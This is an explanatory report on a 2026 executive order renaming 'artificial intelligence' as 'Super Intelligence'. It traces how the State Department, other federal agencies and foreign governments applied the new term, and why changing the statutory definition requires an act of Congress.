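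"Historical records" is harder to apply to websites. The department's separate archived sites for earlier administrations, including one for 2021 to 2025, are plainly historical. But a press release from the spring of 2025 belongs to the current administration and may still be on the department's main site. It is both website content, which the cable covers, and a record of what the department said at the time, which the cable preserves. Leaving it unchanged is safer, because federal law forbids officials to alter records without authority and readers should be able to trust that a dated statement still has its original words.

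The headlines also leave unclear how the cable spells the term. In the order, Trump capitalized "Super Intelligence" and gave the abbreviation "SI". Both headlines use lower case, but that may only be newspaper style. On embassy websites in local languages, the distinction between "Super Intelligence" and "superintelligence" can disappear. Chinese has no capital letters or spaces between words, so a literal translation of "Super Intelligence" is the same as the ordinary Chinese word for superintelligence, 超级智能. An embassy that followed the instruction word for word could seem to be announcing a policy on machines far more capable than people.

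### How the cable compares with the email and the order

The cable was the third instruction on the subject that some State Department staff had received in about a month. Michael Drager's September 22 email, which AP obtained, applied only to the International Organization Affairs bureau. The order applies to all executive departments and agencies, according to the Newsweek article *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

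| Instruction | Whom it binds | Which texts it covers | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drager's email, September 22 | Staff of one State Department bureau | "Documents and positions"; all remarks, positions and press elements | None in the published extracts |
| Executive Order 14434, September 29 | All executive departments and agencies | Official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory documents | Existing laws, regulations, contracts and issued documents keep their wording |
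| Cable, reported October 20 | State Department staff; exact addressees unknown | All official communications, including emails, speeches, websites and official titles | Legal language and historical records |

The cable applies far beyond one bureau and is easier to follow than Drager's email. It gives his staff two exceptions that do not appear in the published part of his email, and it clarifies whether "all references" includes the title of a US law.

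The cable differs less from the order, which already applied to the State Department. Three of the cable's four examples fit the order's list. Websites are on both lists, a speech is a public communication, and an email sent on government business is official correspondence. The cable's exceptions also resemble the limits on the order.

Still, repeating a presidential order in a cable has practical value. Trump directed the order at agencies, and a vice-consul in Lagos may never read the Federal Register. A cable sends that officer the instruction directly from the department. It can also answer questions specific to the department's work. Goudsward reported that the Justice Department's memo did this by extending the new name to court filings "when appropriate".

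Someone could have read "official correspondence" in the order as meaning only formal letters, but the cable reportedly names emails, so even a quick message to a colleague counts if it is official. The department will find the rule hardest to enforce in emails, because usually nobody else reviews them before they are sent. Several people read a cable or a memo to the Secretary before it goes out, and any of them can correct the wording.

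Speeches fall between the two because an ambassador's prepared text goes through other offices, but answers to questions afterward do not. The reported rules do not cover spontaneous remarks, and it would be odd to treat a slip at a press conference as seriously as the wrong term in a published text.

The cable may not bind everyone who works in an embassy. Many embassies house staff from other agencies, such as military attachés and agricultural trade officers. The order covers them through their own departments, which may have issued different instructions or lists of exceptions. The ambassador has authority over most executive branch employees in the country and could ask them all to follow the State Department's version.

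### Official titles

The cable's main addition is officials' titles, which the order's list of documents does not mention. An official's title appears in signature blocks, on business cards and in the delegate lists that governments exchange before a meeting. When the title changes, other people have to decide whether to use the new name when they address the official.

The phrase "official titles" is ambiguous. It most naturally means the titles of people and their posts, but it could also include the names of offices or the titles of documents. The headline and summary of DiMolfetta and Heckman's article contain no example of a title that the department has changed or intends to change.

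The clearest test of the change in terms is the department's Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer. Congress created that post by name in a State Department authorization law passed in December 2023 as part of the annual defense act. The law lets the same person serve as Chief Data Officer, which another federal law requires. By 2024 the department had combined the two jobs under the title "Chief Data and Artificial Intelligence Officer".

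Congress used the title "Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer" in the 2023 law, and the department chose the combined version. The White House Office of Management and Budget also told agencies to appoint Chief AI Officers in March 2024, and it kept the requirement when it replaced that policy in April 2025. The White House can reword its own policy without Congress, but it cannot rename the post in the law.

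The reported rules therefore conflict. The cable covers official titles, so the officer should become the Chief Super Intelligence Officer or the Chief Data and Super Intelligence Officer. But it also preserves legal language, and the current title is in a statute. The department could use the new title on business cards and web pages and the statutory one in legal documents and reports to Congress. Trump took the same approach with "Department of War" in 2025.

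Using the wrong version of the title would probably not invalidate anything the officer did, because the officer's authority comes from the law and the appointment. The larger problem would be confusion, for example if a congressional committee wrote to the Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer and received a reply from someone whose title appears in no law.

Most jobs that involve AI are easier to rename, because Congress has not named them. If an embassy calls an officer an "AI policy adviser", the embassy or the department can usually choose another working title, though the old one may remain in personnel files. For most civil service jobs, federal law requires agencies to use the job-class title in personnel and budget records, but lets them use other titles for internal administration and the public's convenience.

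Likewise, the department can normally rename an office it set up on its own authority, but not one that Congress named. Some offices that work on AI do not have the term in their names. One is the Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy, which the department created in 2022 and which handled much of its diplomacy on AI. The number of renamed offices may therefore be a poor guide to how much of the department's work the new term affects.

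The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office became the Department of War Super Intelligence Office on November 13, with a new logo and web address, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

Names of internal products are a separate problem. ExecutiveGov's *State Department Releases 2026 AI Strategy to Equip Diplomats With New Tools* describes the department's Enterprise Data and Artificial Intelligence Strategy and AI.State, a central collection of AI resources for staff. The strategy came out before the cable, so its cover could keep the old name as a historical record. But the strategy is also a current document that staff have to follow. The department could keep the title until it issues the next edition.

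The name AI.State is harder to leave unchanged than an official's title because employees currently use the tool, and its name appears wherever the department tells them where to go for help. Changing the name on the page would be simple, but changing the address too would break saved links unless the department redirected them.

### Applying the rules to a memo

The following memo is an invented illustration, although the law, press release and British institute it mentions are real. Suppose an officer in Washington drafts this a week after receiving the cable:

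> Subject: Artificial intelligence talks with the United Kingdom
>
> The Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer will meet the UK's AI Security Institute on Thursday. The background papers include the July 2025 press release "White House Unveils America's AI Action Plan". US law defines "artificial intelligence" as "a machine-based system" that meets several conditions.

The officer has to consider each reference separately, because replacing every instance of the old name would produce several mistakes. The memo would call the British institute the "SI Security Institute", which does not exist, and would attribute a definition of "Super Intelligence" to a law that does not contain the term.

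| Part of the memo | Reported rule that applies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Subject line | The cable covers official communications | Change to "Super Intelligence talks with the United Kingdom" |
| Quotation from the statute | The cable preserves legal language | Keep "artificial intelligence" |
| Title of the 2025 press release | The cable preserves historical records, but its reported terms do not mention new citations of them | No explicit answer; keeping the title is the sensible reading |
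| The official's job title | The cable covers official titles but preserves legal language | No clear answer, because Congress named the post |
| Name of the British institute | None | No answer; keeping the name is the sensible reading |

The subject line is the easy case because the officer wrote it for a new document and it quotes nobody. But someone who later searches the department's files for "artificial intelligence" could find nothing after October 2026. The department also files messages by standard subject codes, so using the same code before and after the change would keep the papers together. Otherwise, researchers would need to search for both names.

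When quoting Congress, the officer must keep the original term but can use "Super Intelligence" in the next sentence. A short note that the two terms mean the same thing in US government usage would keep the reader from thinking the subject had changed.

It is less clear whether the exception covers the press release's title when the officer cites it in a new memo. The press release itself is a historical record, so nobody should edit it, but the exception could be read to protect only the old document. That reading would defeat the purpose of a citation, which is to help the reader find the source. The White House's September fact sheet doesn't settle the question, because it changed one older title and kept another.

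For the job title, the officer should ask the official's office which version it uses. If no one has decided, the statutory title is the safer choice, because it is certainly correct in law and the cable's exception gives the officer a reason to use it. The officer could also name the person without the title, though that would not work in a formal list of delegates.

The name of Britain's AI Security Institute fits none of the reported categories, because it is not a State Department title, American legal language or an old record. Washington cannot rename the institute, which belongs to another government. That government chose the name in February 2025, when it replaced "Safety" with "Security". A strict reader might still cite the order's clause against acknowledging the old terms, but a memo that changed the name could send its reader looking for the wrong organization.

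A careful officer could therefore send this version:

> Subject: Super Intelligence talks with the United Kingdom
>
> The Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer will meet the UK's AI Security Institute on Thursday. The background papers include the July 2025 press release "White House Unveils America's AI Action Plan". The executive branch now uses "Super Intelligence" for what US law calls "artificial intelligence" and defines as "a machine-based system" that meets several conditions.

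Only the subject line and the last sentence have changed. The old name still appears four times, including twice as "AI", always in a name, a title or a reference to the law. A supervisor who wanted visible compliance might object and insist on the new job title. Under the cable's reported terms, the officer would have a good defense for keeping the old name in the legal reference and a reasonable one for keeping it elsewhere.

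## The new term in dealings with other governments, October to December 2026

The State Department can choose the wording its own staff use, but other governments have to agree to the wording of a joint text. From October to December 2026, the new term appeared in a science declaration that 16 other countries endorsed, in American accounts of talks with China, and on a State Department page about supply chains. It seems to have caused little open dispute, partly because foreign officials could accept the American wording in one document and keep saying "AI" elsewhere.

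### The Kyoto Vision for science

On October 4, five days after Trump signed the order, Michael Kratsios launched the Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science at an annual science forum in Japan. The one-page declaration covers how governments fund research, how scientists use AI, and how countries train young researchers. IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026) lists 16 other endorsers. Seven are European: the United Kingdom, Germany, Italy, Poland, Greece, Bulgaria and Cyprus. The rest are Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, New Zealand, Chile, Argentina and the United Arab Emirates.

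The White House alone wrote its October 4 statement about the declaration, and followed the order closely. Inside the Suits counted seven uses of "super intelligence" or "SI" in the statement and none of "AI". The statement quotes Kratsios as predicting that "super intelligence applied to science" will be history's greatest force for democratizing research.

The declaration itself uses the new term, as does the White House's description of it. Constantin (2026), in *SoftBank's Masayoshi Son says superintelligence in the wrong hands*, reported that the declaration never uses the words "artificial intelligence". Rønning (2026), in *Ber Norge vise mot og avvise omstridt Trump-initiativ*, an article for the Norwegian research magazine Forskerforum, found that the text refers to artificial intelligence by Trump's preferred new word, which Rønning translates as "superintelligens". The other 16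 governments therefore endorsed the American term.

Seventeen governments back the declaration, but the drafting looks mostly American. Kratsios's office led the initiative, and the declaration borrows heavily from *Science: A New Golden Age*, a 123-page report that Kratsios gave Trump in July, according to *Don't be dazzled by fools' gold* (Curry, 2026). Norway's education ministry told Rønning that Kratsios's office had said Norway could join later, which suggests that latecomers accept the text as it stands.

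South Korea's government continued to use "AI" after endorsing the declaration. iNews24's *배경훈 "과학기술 정책, 대전환 필요한 시점"* (2026) describes the declaration as covering the use of "인공지능" ("artificial intelligence") for science. South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, who took part in the launch, cited innovation in "AI" technology as a reason to overhaul research policy. He also met Kratsios to discuss what the Korean report calls the two countries' science and "AI" policies. Curry, who wrote for a British-based research institute and had no government's wording to follow, also used "AI" to paraphrase the declaration's passage on the technology.

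The wording could have caused more trouble than it did, because another speaker in Kyoto used almost the same word for something dangerous. Masayoshi Son, the founder of SoftBank, which has invested $64.6 billion in OpenAI, appeared beside Kratsios and warned that superintelligence in the wrong hands could become "super dangerous". Constantin reported that Son said countries had to build trust to control the threat. A listener who thought both men meant the same thing would have concluded that 17 governments were promising to give researchers wider access to the technology Son wanted them to contain.

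The declaration's content makes that reading unlikely. According to the White House's account, as relayed by IANS, ministers recognized that the technology is already speeding up existing research tasks, so they must have meant systems that exist, such as programs that predict the shape of a protein.

In Kyoto, the ministers promised to make "SI tools" available to more researchers, along with data, computing power and laboratories. Replacing "SI tools" with "AI tools" would not change what a government has to do to keep that pledge. Curry found no specific commitments in the text, so a government would not have to do much under either term.

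The endorsement also doesn't change other countries' laws. Six of the endorsers belong to the European Union, whose AI Act regulates "AI systems" under its own definition. Germany's endorsement of a page about "super intelligence" doesn't affect whether that law applies to a German company.

The objections that followed were mainly about research policy rather than the new name. The German Rectors' Conference, which represents universities, questioned the phrase "new institutional models" and said that scientific principles should guide funding before political ones. Germany's main research funder said it would watch whether Washington used the declaration to weaken universities' independence, Rønning reported. Norway had not decided by October 22 whether to join. Annelin Eriksen, president of the Norwegian Academy of Science and Letters, urged the government to refuse, saying that signing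 would lend support to Trump's science policy.

Rønning also reported that American scientists in the group Stand Up for Science worried the White House could use foreign support for the declaration in arguments at home. The administration could also use that support to promote the name. Trump told the UN he hoped the world's documents would change, and the administration can now point to the declaration, which 16 other governments endorsed. But their endorsement would be weak evidence that they had adopted the term, given how South Korea's minister spoke at the same event.

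### The US–China dialogue

In September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on the technology and a channel for dealing with incidents. Axios reported this under the headline "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions". It put the administration's name for the dialogue in quotation marks and used its own ordinary word, "AI", for the dispute behind it.

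Washington made the announcement, so the name in the headline is the American description of the dialogue and doesn't show what China agreed to call it. When officials from the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024, China's foreign ministry called it the first meeting of an intergovernmental dialogue on 人工智能, or artificial intelligence.

A difference in names is easier to manage with China than with Britain. An agreement with Britain would be written in English, so both sides would have to settle on one term. An agreement with China normally has an English and a Chinese text, so the English could say "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese says 人工智能. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the two terms would be presumed to mean the same thing. It would still be wise to define the subject in the agreement, in case a translator renders the American name literally, using the Chinese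 word for superintelligence.

An agreement to hold talks imposes few duties, and the name doesn't change them, but it could affect what the officials discuss. If Chinese officials prepared for a meeting on superintelligence in the researchers' sense, they might bring experts on losing control of future systems, while the Americans came to discuss the use of current commercial models for hacking.

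A misunderstanding could do the most harm in the incident channel. If an AI agent run by a Chinese company broke into an American hospital's network, a US official might send Beijing an urgent message about an "SI incident". A translator who did not know about the order could report that the Americans believed they had encountered a superintelligent machine. The two governments can easily avoid this by agreeing on a glossary in advance, or by using the first message to describe what the system did without categorizing it.

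### The Shenzhen talks

Trump and Xi discussed the technology again in Shenzhen in November. They issued no joint text that settles what they agreed, so the evidence is each side's later statements.

| Account | What it reports | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | The two leaders agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed; no details | US alone |
| Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | Humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI | US alone |
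| China's government | The two countries should keep AI "always under human control" | China alone |

Catherine Thorbecke reported Trump's remark and China's account in a December column, *The AI arms race has a new front*, which uses "AI" in its English version of the Chinese position. Voice of America reported Bessent's remark.

Voice of America's headline on Bessent's account began "US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI". The US government owns the broadcaster, though a law protects its journalists from political interference. The headline is good evidence that the new term had reached a federal newsroom, but editors write headlines, so it reveals little about what Xi agreed to or even which word Bessent used.

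These accounts differ in substance. Bessent described a rule about military decisions. The Chinese phrase is wider, since it could apply to a factory robot or a chatbot, and vaguer, since "under human control" might mean only that somebody can switch the system off. A person could also be "involved" in a decision to fire a missile just by approving a computer's recommendation in a few seconds. According to Voice of America, no written statement after the talks included the commitment Bessent described.

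Even if Bessent's account and the headline had both said "AI", the United States would have been claiming a specific military commitment that neither government had published. But the new name would matter a great deal if the two sides tried to write the commitment down. As the order uses the term, a promise to keep humans in control of "military SI" would cover software that picks out vehicles in drone footage today. A government that wanted to avoid the promise could choose the researchers' meaning, which covers no weapon that either army has.

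Negotiators can avoid the choice of term by naming the decision instead of the technology. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement applies to any system that might make that decision in a person's place, whatever the software is called.

Trump seems to know that "SI" is his term and not Xi's. In an interview that CBS broadcast on November 8, he said Xi was "all in to SI, as I call it", according to Inside the Suits. He was describing Xi's enthusiasm for the technology, and by adding "as I call it" he acknowledged that other people call it something else. The interviewer said "AI" throughout. Trump also said he did not mind guardrails provided they did not leave the country "in a deep second position". A negotiator can learn more about the American position from that condition than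 from the choice between "AI" and "SI".

### The Pax Silica page

Pax Silica is a State Department initiative, begun in December 2025, that works with friendly countries to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centers. In early December 2026, Newsweek found that the department's page on the initiative used the new term at the top and "AI" four times further down.

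The department writes this page alone, so it did not have to persuade a foreign partner to use the new term, and the October cable reportedly covers websites. Most likely, somebody updated the opening and left the older text below it. Some of the four uses may be correct, for example in an earlier document's title. Still, a reader who does not know about the order could take "super intelligence" and "AI" for separate subjects and conclude that the initiative now had a more ambitious purpose.

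Partner governments joined Pax Silica through a declaration that predates the new name, and the department cannot change the wording they accepted by editing a web page. Japan, South Korea and Singapore, which took part from the start, also endorsed the Kyoto Vision, so they have a supply-chain declaration with Washington from before the change and a science declaration from after it. If American officials propose a new Pax Silica text, those governments will have to decide whether to accept "super intelligence" in a document about chips and minerals, where the obligations could be much more concrete than in the Kyoto Vision.

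## How other agencies applied the order, October to December 2026

In early December, Giella found officials "mostly compliant" with the order, but found that the websites of several large departments used both "SI" and "AI", as the State Department's Pax Silica page did. Agencies had switched at different speeds. The White House used the new name in an announcement on the day Trump signed the order, but took several weeks to change the menu on its website. The Pentagon renamed an office in November, and the Energy Department was still listing research projects with "AI" in their names.

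### White House websites

The White House used the new name in its September 29 fact sheet, even for a policy framework from March. But the menu above the fact sheet still listed "Lead the World in AI" and a link to "AI.Gov". A site's menu usually comes from a shared template, so whoever wrote the fact sheet probably had no control over it.

Inside the Suits recorded the wording of White House pages on three dates in October. Axios looked at some of the same sites on October 8, according to Raw Story's *Trump's rebrand escapade hits 'enemy' speedbump within the White House* (2026).

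| Date | White House home page | AI.gov |
|---|---|---|
| October 2 | "Lead the World in AI" and "AI.Gov" in the menu; "Super Intelligence" nowhere | Title "President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan"; "AI" 45 times, "Super Intelligence" never |
| October 5 | Still "Lead the World in AI"; "Super Intelligence" nowhere | – |
| October 8 | – | "SI.gov" in oversized type; web address still AI.gov |
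| October 29 | "Lead the World in SI" and a link to SI.gov in the menu; one "AI.Gov" link left | Title "SI.gov", followed by "America's Super Intelligence Initiatives"; "AI" nowhere |

The October 8 change was mostly cosmetic. The new address, SI.gov, led to an error page. The Office of Science and Technology Policy still used "artificial intelligence" on its website, although its director, Michael Kratsios, was responsible for drafting the new legal definition. The Internet Archive's last readable copy of AI.gov, also from October 8, has the old title. Either the Archive made its copy before the White House put up the new heading, or the White House changed the heading first and the title later.

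AI.gov went from 45 uses of "AI" to none in 27 days. The site had presented the president's plan, "America's AI Action Plan", and its text can no longer include that title, even though the order allows issued documents to keep their titles. The White House may have removed the reference, reworded it or put the title in an image, which a word count would miss.

An Axios reporter also asked the chatbot on America.gov, another federal website, about AI. It answered that the executive branch uses "Super Intelligence (SI)", not the "older term". The site's operators could have produced this answer with one written instruction to the model, whereas web staff have to edit ordinary pages one at a time. The chatbot also avoided repeating the old name by calling it the "older term", which is a fairly literal way to follow the order's clause against acknowledging it.

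New White House projects used the new name from the start. Giella reported that one of them was a competition for children to explore "super intelligence".

### The NIST notice

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes voluntary technical standards for AI, responded within three days of the order. According to Wiley Rein, by October 2 it had posted a notice that it "is working to update its communications to incorporate the term". The notice does not commit NIST to renaming its existing programs and publications.

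The best known of those publications is the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST issued in January 2023 to help organizations find and reduce the risks of the AI systems they build or use. It can keep its title under the order, but a second edition would be a new document, and a new title could cause trouble outside the federal government. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 offers companies a defense if they substantially comply with the most recent version of a NIST supplement to the framework. The law cites the supplement by its full title, which includes "Artificial Intelligence". If NIST published the next version under another name, lawyers could dispute whether it was the same document. The law also accepts other recognized frameworks, so a careful company would probably keep its defense.

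The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of NIST that tests advanced models, would be easier to rename. The Commerce Department, which oversees NIST, changed its name from "AI Safety Institute" in June 2025 without an act of Congress.

Wiley Rein warned that federal terminology could diverge from the terms used in international industry standards and companies' compliance programs. NIST faces more of this risk than most agencies because its staff help write international standards. The main international committee for AI standards is titled "Artificial intelligence", and the United States cannot change that alone. NIST staff may therefore have to write "SI" in their own reports and "AI" in the standards they negotiate, much as American diplomats switch terms when they quote a UN resolution.

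### The Super Intelligence Force and the Justice Department's task force

On October 4, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on Truth Social. He had proposed it in September as an "AI Force". The announcement came days after he met the leaders of the country's largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026).

Carter (2026) reported in the Washington Examiner article *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, would lead the Super Intelligence Force. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would also take part. Inside the Suits noted that Trump, in his post, put Clayton in charge along with the Pentagon's head of research and the leaders of the Federal Trade Commission and the Office of Personnel Management, which manages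 the civil service.

Trump assigned the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's efforts to make the United States the leader in the technology, but did not explain what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). As of the evening of October 5, Inside the Suits had found no order or memorandum establishing the Force on the White House site.

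The Justice Department created a task force with a name very similar to that of the White House's Super Intelligence Force. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) reported on November 6 that the group would coordinate the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and be its main link to the White House force.

The Force and the task force are therefore separate bodies. Giella mistakenly treats them as one, describing a "Super Intelligence Task Force" under Clayton that issued guidance on compliance, but the guidance came from Justice. In its December 3 announcement, the Department of Justice (2026) refers to "its" task force and names one of its officials, Associate Deputy Attorney General Stephen Weiss, as a co-chair. The two bodies are easy to confuse because The News International also calls Clayton's group a "task force". Justice had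 set up a separate AI Litigation Task Force in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws.

On October 6, the department had told its staff to use the new name. Its December announcement uses "SI" or "Super Intelligence" throughout, including in quotations from Attorney General Todd Blanche and two other officials, and never uses "AI". The guidance itself covers how prosecutors should judge the compliance programs of companies that "develop, deploy, or use SI". A compliance program is the rules, training and checks a company uses to make sure its staff obey the law.

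*DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reported that the nine-page memo cites the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which technology executives signed in September. According to Smalley, the Justice Department wrote that it would not be a "general regulator" of AI but would prosecute "SI misconduct". Smalley added "artificial intelligence" in brackets after "SI" to clarify the term for readers.

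Companies may need the same help. The department expects them to be ready to explain their tools to prosecutors, but a manager who took "SI" in the researchers' sense could conclude that the guidance was only for a few leading AI developers and stop reading. That would be a poor excuse later, because the department is applying existing laws, which cover fraud committed with software whatever the software is called. But the department also wants to encourage good internal controls, and it will have less success with companies that do not realize the memo applies to them.

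### The Pentagon's Super Intelligence Office

On November 13 the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) the "Super Intelligence Office". The new name also drops "Digital", so it describes less of the office's work than the old one did. The Pentagon formed the office in 2022 by merging its AI center with data and software teams, and the office still supports the War Data Platform, according to Newsroom America.

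Cameron Stanley, who runs the office, announced that it had "moved beyond experimental prototypes" and would use "sovereign Super Intelligence" to secure military superiority. Its mission is now to create an "SI-First" military. Moving beyond prototypes means getting existing tools to troops, which doesn't require a machine that outthinks people. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, Military Times, 2026) reported that some experts call the government's new term "more aspirational than accurate".

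The Pentagon launched the logo, the SI.mil address and new LinkedIn and X accounts with the announcement, and gave itself several more weeks to update internal systems, applications and the headquarters of its component organizations. Existing programs, requests for bids and partnerships continued as before. One program, the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and helps commanders follow a battle, did not need a new name because its existing name did not include "AI".

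*Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported on November 24 that the redesigned website's leadership page listed only Stanley and the principal deputy, Andy Mapes, while earlier versions had named other officials. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who ran Maven. An anonymous source told Vincent that the program's director, Army Colonel Molly Solsbury, no longer held the post and that several other senior positions were empty.

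Savan Kong, the Pentagon's first chief experience officer, told Vincent that every new team reorganizes but that "who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail". The military and its suppliers need to know whom to hold responsible for the software. The complaint is fair, but the order is not to blame. Trump told agencies to change a term, which they can do without taking down their officials' names. The office may just have used the rebrand as an occasion to rebuild its website.

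### Health and Energy

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) used the new name for software it was testing on requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The software finds records, identifies duplicates and proposes which passages to black out. Robles (2026) reported the test on November 30 in *HHS tests AI in FOIA processing, launches ‘radical transparency’ website*. HHS's *SI FOIA Pilot Overview* introduces the software as "secure, tailored Super Intelligence (SI)" and uses "SI" from then on.

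In one test, the software processed 13,089 pages in 8 hours and 4 minutes and made 148,813 redactions. HHS reports that it missed no name, personal address or identifying number on the pages people checked, and that its error rate is below 5 percent. The department does not explain what counts as an error. If it means a wrong redaction, a rate of 5 percent would mean about 7,400 mistakes in that test. The tool could still save months of work, but HHS says analysts review and approve every suggestion, which the name "Super Intelligence" does not convey.

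The change of vocabulary also makes it harder for the software to find all the relevant documents. HHS staff can now use it to search the department's records directly, and a search for "artificial intelligence" should find documents that contain only "SI".

The Energy Department used both "Super Intelligence" and "AI" in an announcement of awards under the Genesis Mission. Trump ordered the mission in November 2025 to bring the government, technology companies and universities together to turn government data into scientific discoveries (Beaumont, 2025, *Trump orders ‘Genesis Mission’ for AI companies to work on scientific breakthroughs*, AP). The department wrote that the new awards would "advance the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science". Giella found that half of the 12 Office of Science projects on the list had "AI" in their names, including AXIS ("AI-extended Interfacial Separations")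 and MAESTRO, whose full name begins "Multi-agent AI Expert".

Giella gives the list as an example of agencies mixing the terms, but the mixture may be correct. Research teams normally name their own projects when they apply for money, and most teams do not work for the executive branch. Anyone looking for a project's results will need the name the team uses in its papers. The change would also spoil some acronyms. AXIS takes its first letter from "AI", so "SI-extended" would turn it into SXIS. The department used the new term in its own sentence and left the teams' names unchanged, as a careful official would when applying the order to a quotation.

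### Chief AI officers and the budget office

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) still requires agencies to have chief AI officers. FedScoop reported that the Trump administration also kept the council where these officers meet, though some of its members changed. The order raised the question of whether the officers' titles should change too.

OMB would be the natural office to answer it. In April 2025 it issued the two government-wide policies on using and buying AI that the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) describes. But as of its November 8 entry, Inside the Suits' dated list of developments since the order included no OMB guidance on the new term. State and Justice each sent instructions to their own staff, and NIST posted its own notice. These separate actions are consistent with a lack of common rules but do not prove it, because departments often add their own instructions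 to OMB's.

Without common guidance, an agency has good arguments for either keeping or changing the title "Chief AI Officer." OMB's 2025 policy requiring the post had already been issued, so it still uses that title. But a staff list on an agency's website is a public communication, which the order covers. Vincent says agencies must change job titles too, although the order's list of documents does not mention them. DiMolfetta and Heckman reported an explicit rule on titles only for the State Department.

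The new title would also be easy to confuse with another when abbreviated. Officials shorten "chief AI officer" to CAIO, so the new version would be CSIO, and most agencies also have a CISO, or chief information security officer. A typing error could send a message about a security breach to the wrong person.

The Pentagon has already renamed the office, but the title of the person who runs it is more complicated. Before the change, *Leadership*, a page on CDAO's old website, listed Stanley as Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer. Congress has used that title in several defense laws, some of which give the officer specific duties, so the Pentagon has the same problem that the State Department has with its own chief AI officer.

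### Which texts changed first

Officials adopted the new name fastest in text they were writing anyway. The White House used it in the fact sheet on September 29 and in the Kyoto statement on October 4. New bodies took the name almost as quickly because they had no old signs, links or letterheads to replace.

Existing websites took longer to update, and officials tended to start at the top of a page, as they did with the State Department's Pax Silica page. AI.gov had a large new heading by October 8 and a new title by October 29, when the White House menu still had one "AI.Gov" link. The Pentagon took about six weeks to rename its AI office, which is not slow given that it had to prepare a logo, a web address and several accounts.

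Agencies have been slowest to change names that other people depend on. The White House retitled AI.gov but kept the old address working because many other sites link to it. People outside the government who use NIST's framework and the Genesis projects know them by their existing names. Officials have good reason to keep such names, so some remaining uses of "AI" may be permanent.

The order set no deadline, so the dates show roughly how quickly agencies acted, not whether they disobeyed. Nobody outside the White House, for example, recorded the day AI.gov got its new title. Giella's examples show that mixed pages exist but not how common they are, because a reporter looking for inconsistency will choose pages that have it. A simple word count also treats a menu item nobody updated the same as a correctly quoted title. By that count, the Energy Department did worse than the White House,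 although Energy used its projects' real names and the White House gave a March framework a name it did not have at the time.

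## The draft legal definition, a promised ban and those who refuse the term

Executive Order 14434 gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, until November 28, 2026, to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence. No draft was public by early December. By then Trump had promised to ban the term "artificial intelligence," and California's governor and a leading House Democrat had refused to stop using it.

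### The definition due on November 28

Besides a definition, Kratsios's proposal had to cover possible changes to references to AI in existing statutes and any further executive action that might be appropriate, according to Dickey. Wiley Rein adds that Kratsios was to consult the heads of other agencies where necessary.

Inside the Suits' November 8 entry still listed the proposal as due. On December 6, eight days after the deadline, Giella explained the term using the definition the order borrows from existing law. Kratsios may still have met the deadline, because the order tells him to send the proposal to Trump, not to Congress or the public. If he did, the text could stay private until the White House released it.

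The main choice in any draft is whether to change only the name or also what it covers. Keeping the 2021 definition and replacing only the two words would leave every AI program as it is. Limiting Super Intelligence to the most capable systems would bring the name closer to its ordinary meaning, but Congress would then need another term for everything else. For example, the National Science Foundation funds a network of AI research institutes under the 2021 law. If that law covered only the most capable systems, a university team that trains small models to recognize crop diseases might no longer qualify for funding.

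Wiley Rein expected the proposal to build on Kratsios's September 23 statement to the UN Security Council, in which he promoted American technology, described US work on testing models and opposed new international bodies. Those policy positions do not settle whether software such as a spam filter should count as Super Intelligence.

### Why it takes an act of Congress

Trump's order uses the statutory definition in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act. Congress passed that act as part of a defense act, Public Law 116-283, according to CounselStack. Trump had vetoed the defense act for unrelated reasons, and Congress overrode the veto on January 1, 2021.

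To make or change a law under the Constitution, both houses of Congress must pass the same text, which the president can then sign or veto. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let presidents cancel individual spending items after signing a bill, because a president who did so was in effect amending a statute alone. Replacing a statute's key term by executive order would raise the same problem. Trump can recommend a bill, but a member of Congress has to introduce it.

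Wiley Rein named several laws that the proposal would probably affect:

- the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which contains the definition;
- the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which funds research and American chip production;
- the laws that authorize NIST's work on AI standards; and
- the laws that authorize research at the National Science Foundation and the Energy Department.

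A complete change would also affect the 2018 defense act, which has its own definition of AI, and the statutes that created the chief AI officers' posts at the State Department and the Pentagon.

Congress would not have to edit each law separately. When it renamed the General Accounting Office the Government Accountability Office in 2004, it added a clause under which any reference to the old name counts as a reference to the new one. Rosa's Law of 2010 is a closer precedent because it changed a general term, replacing "mental retardation" with "intellectual disability" in federal health, education and labor statutes. Congress specified that the change did not affect who was covered or require states to change their own laws. A bill on Super Intelligence could use the same two safeguards.

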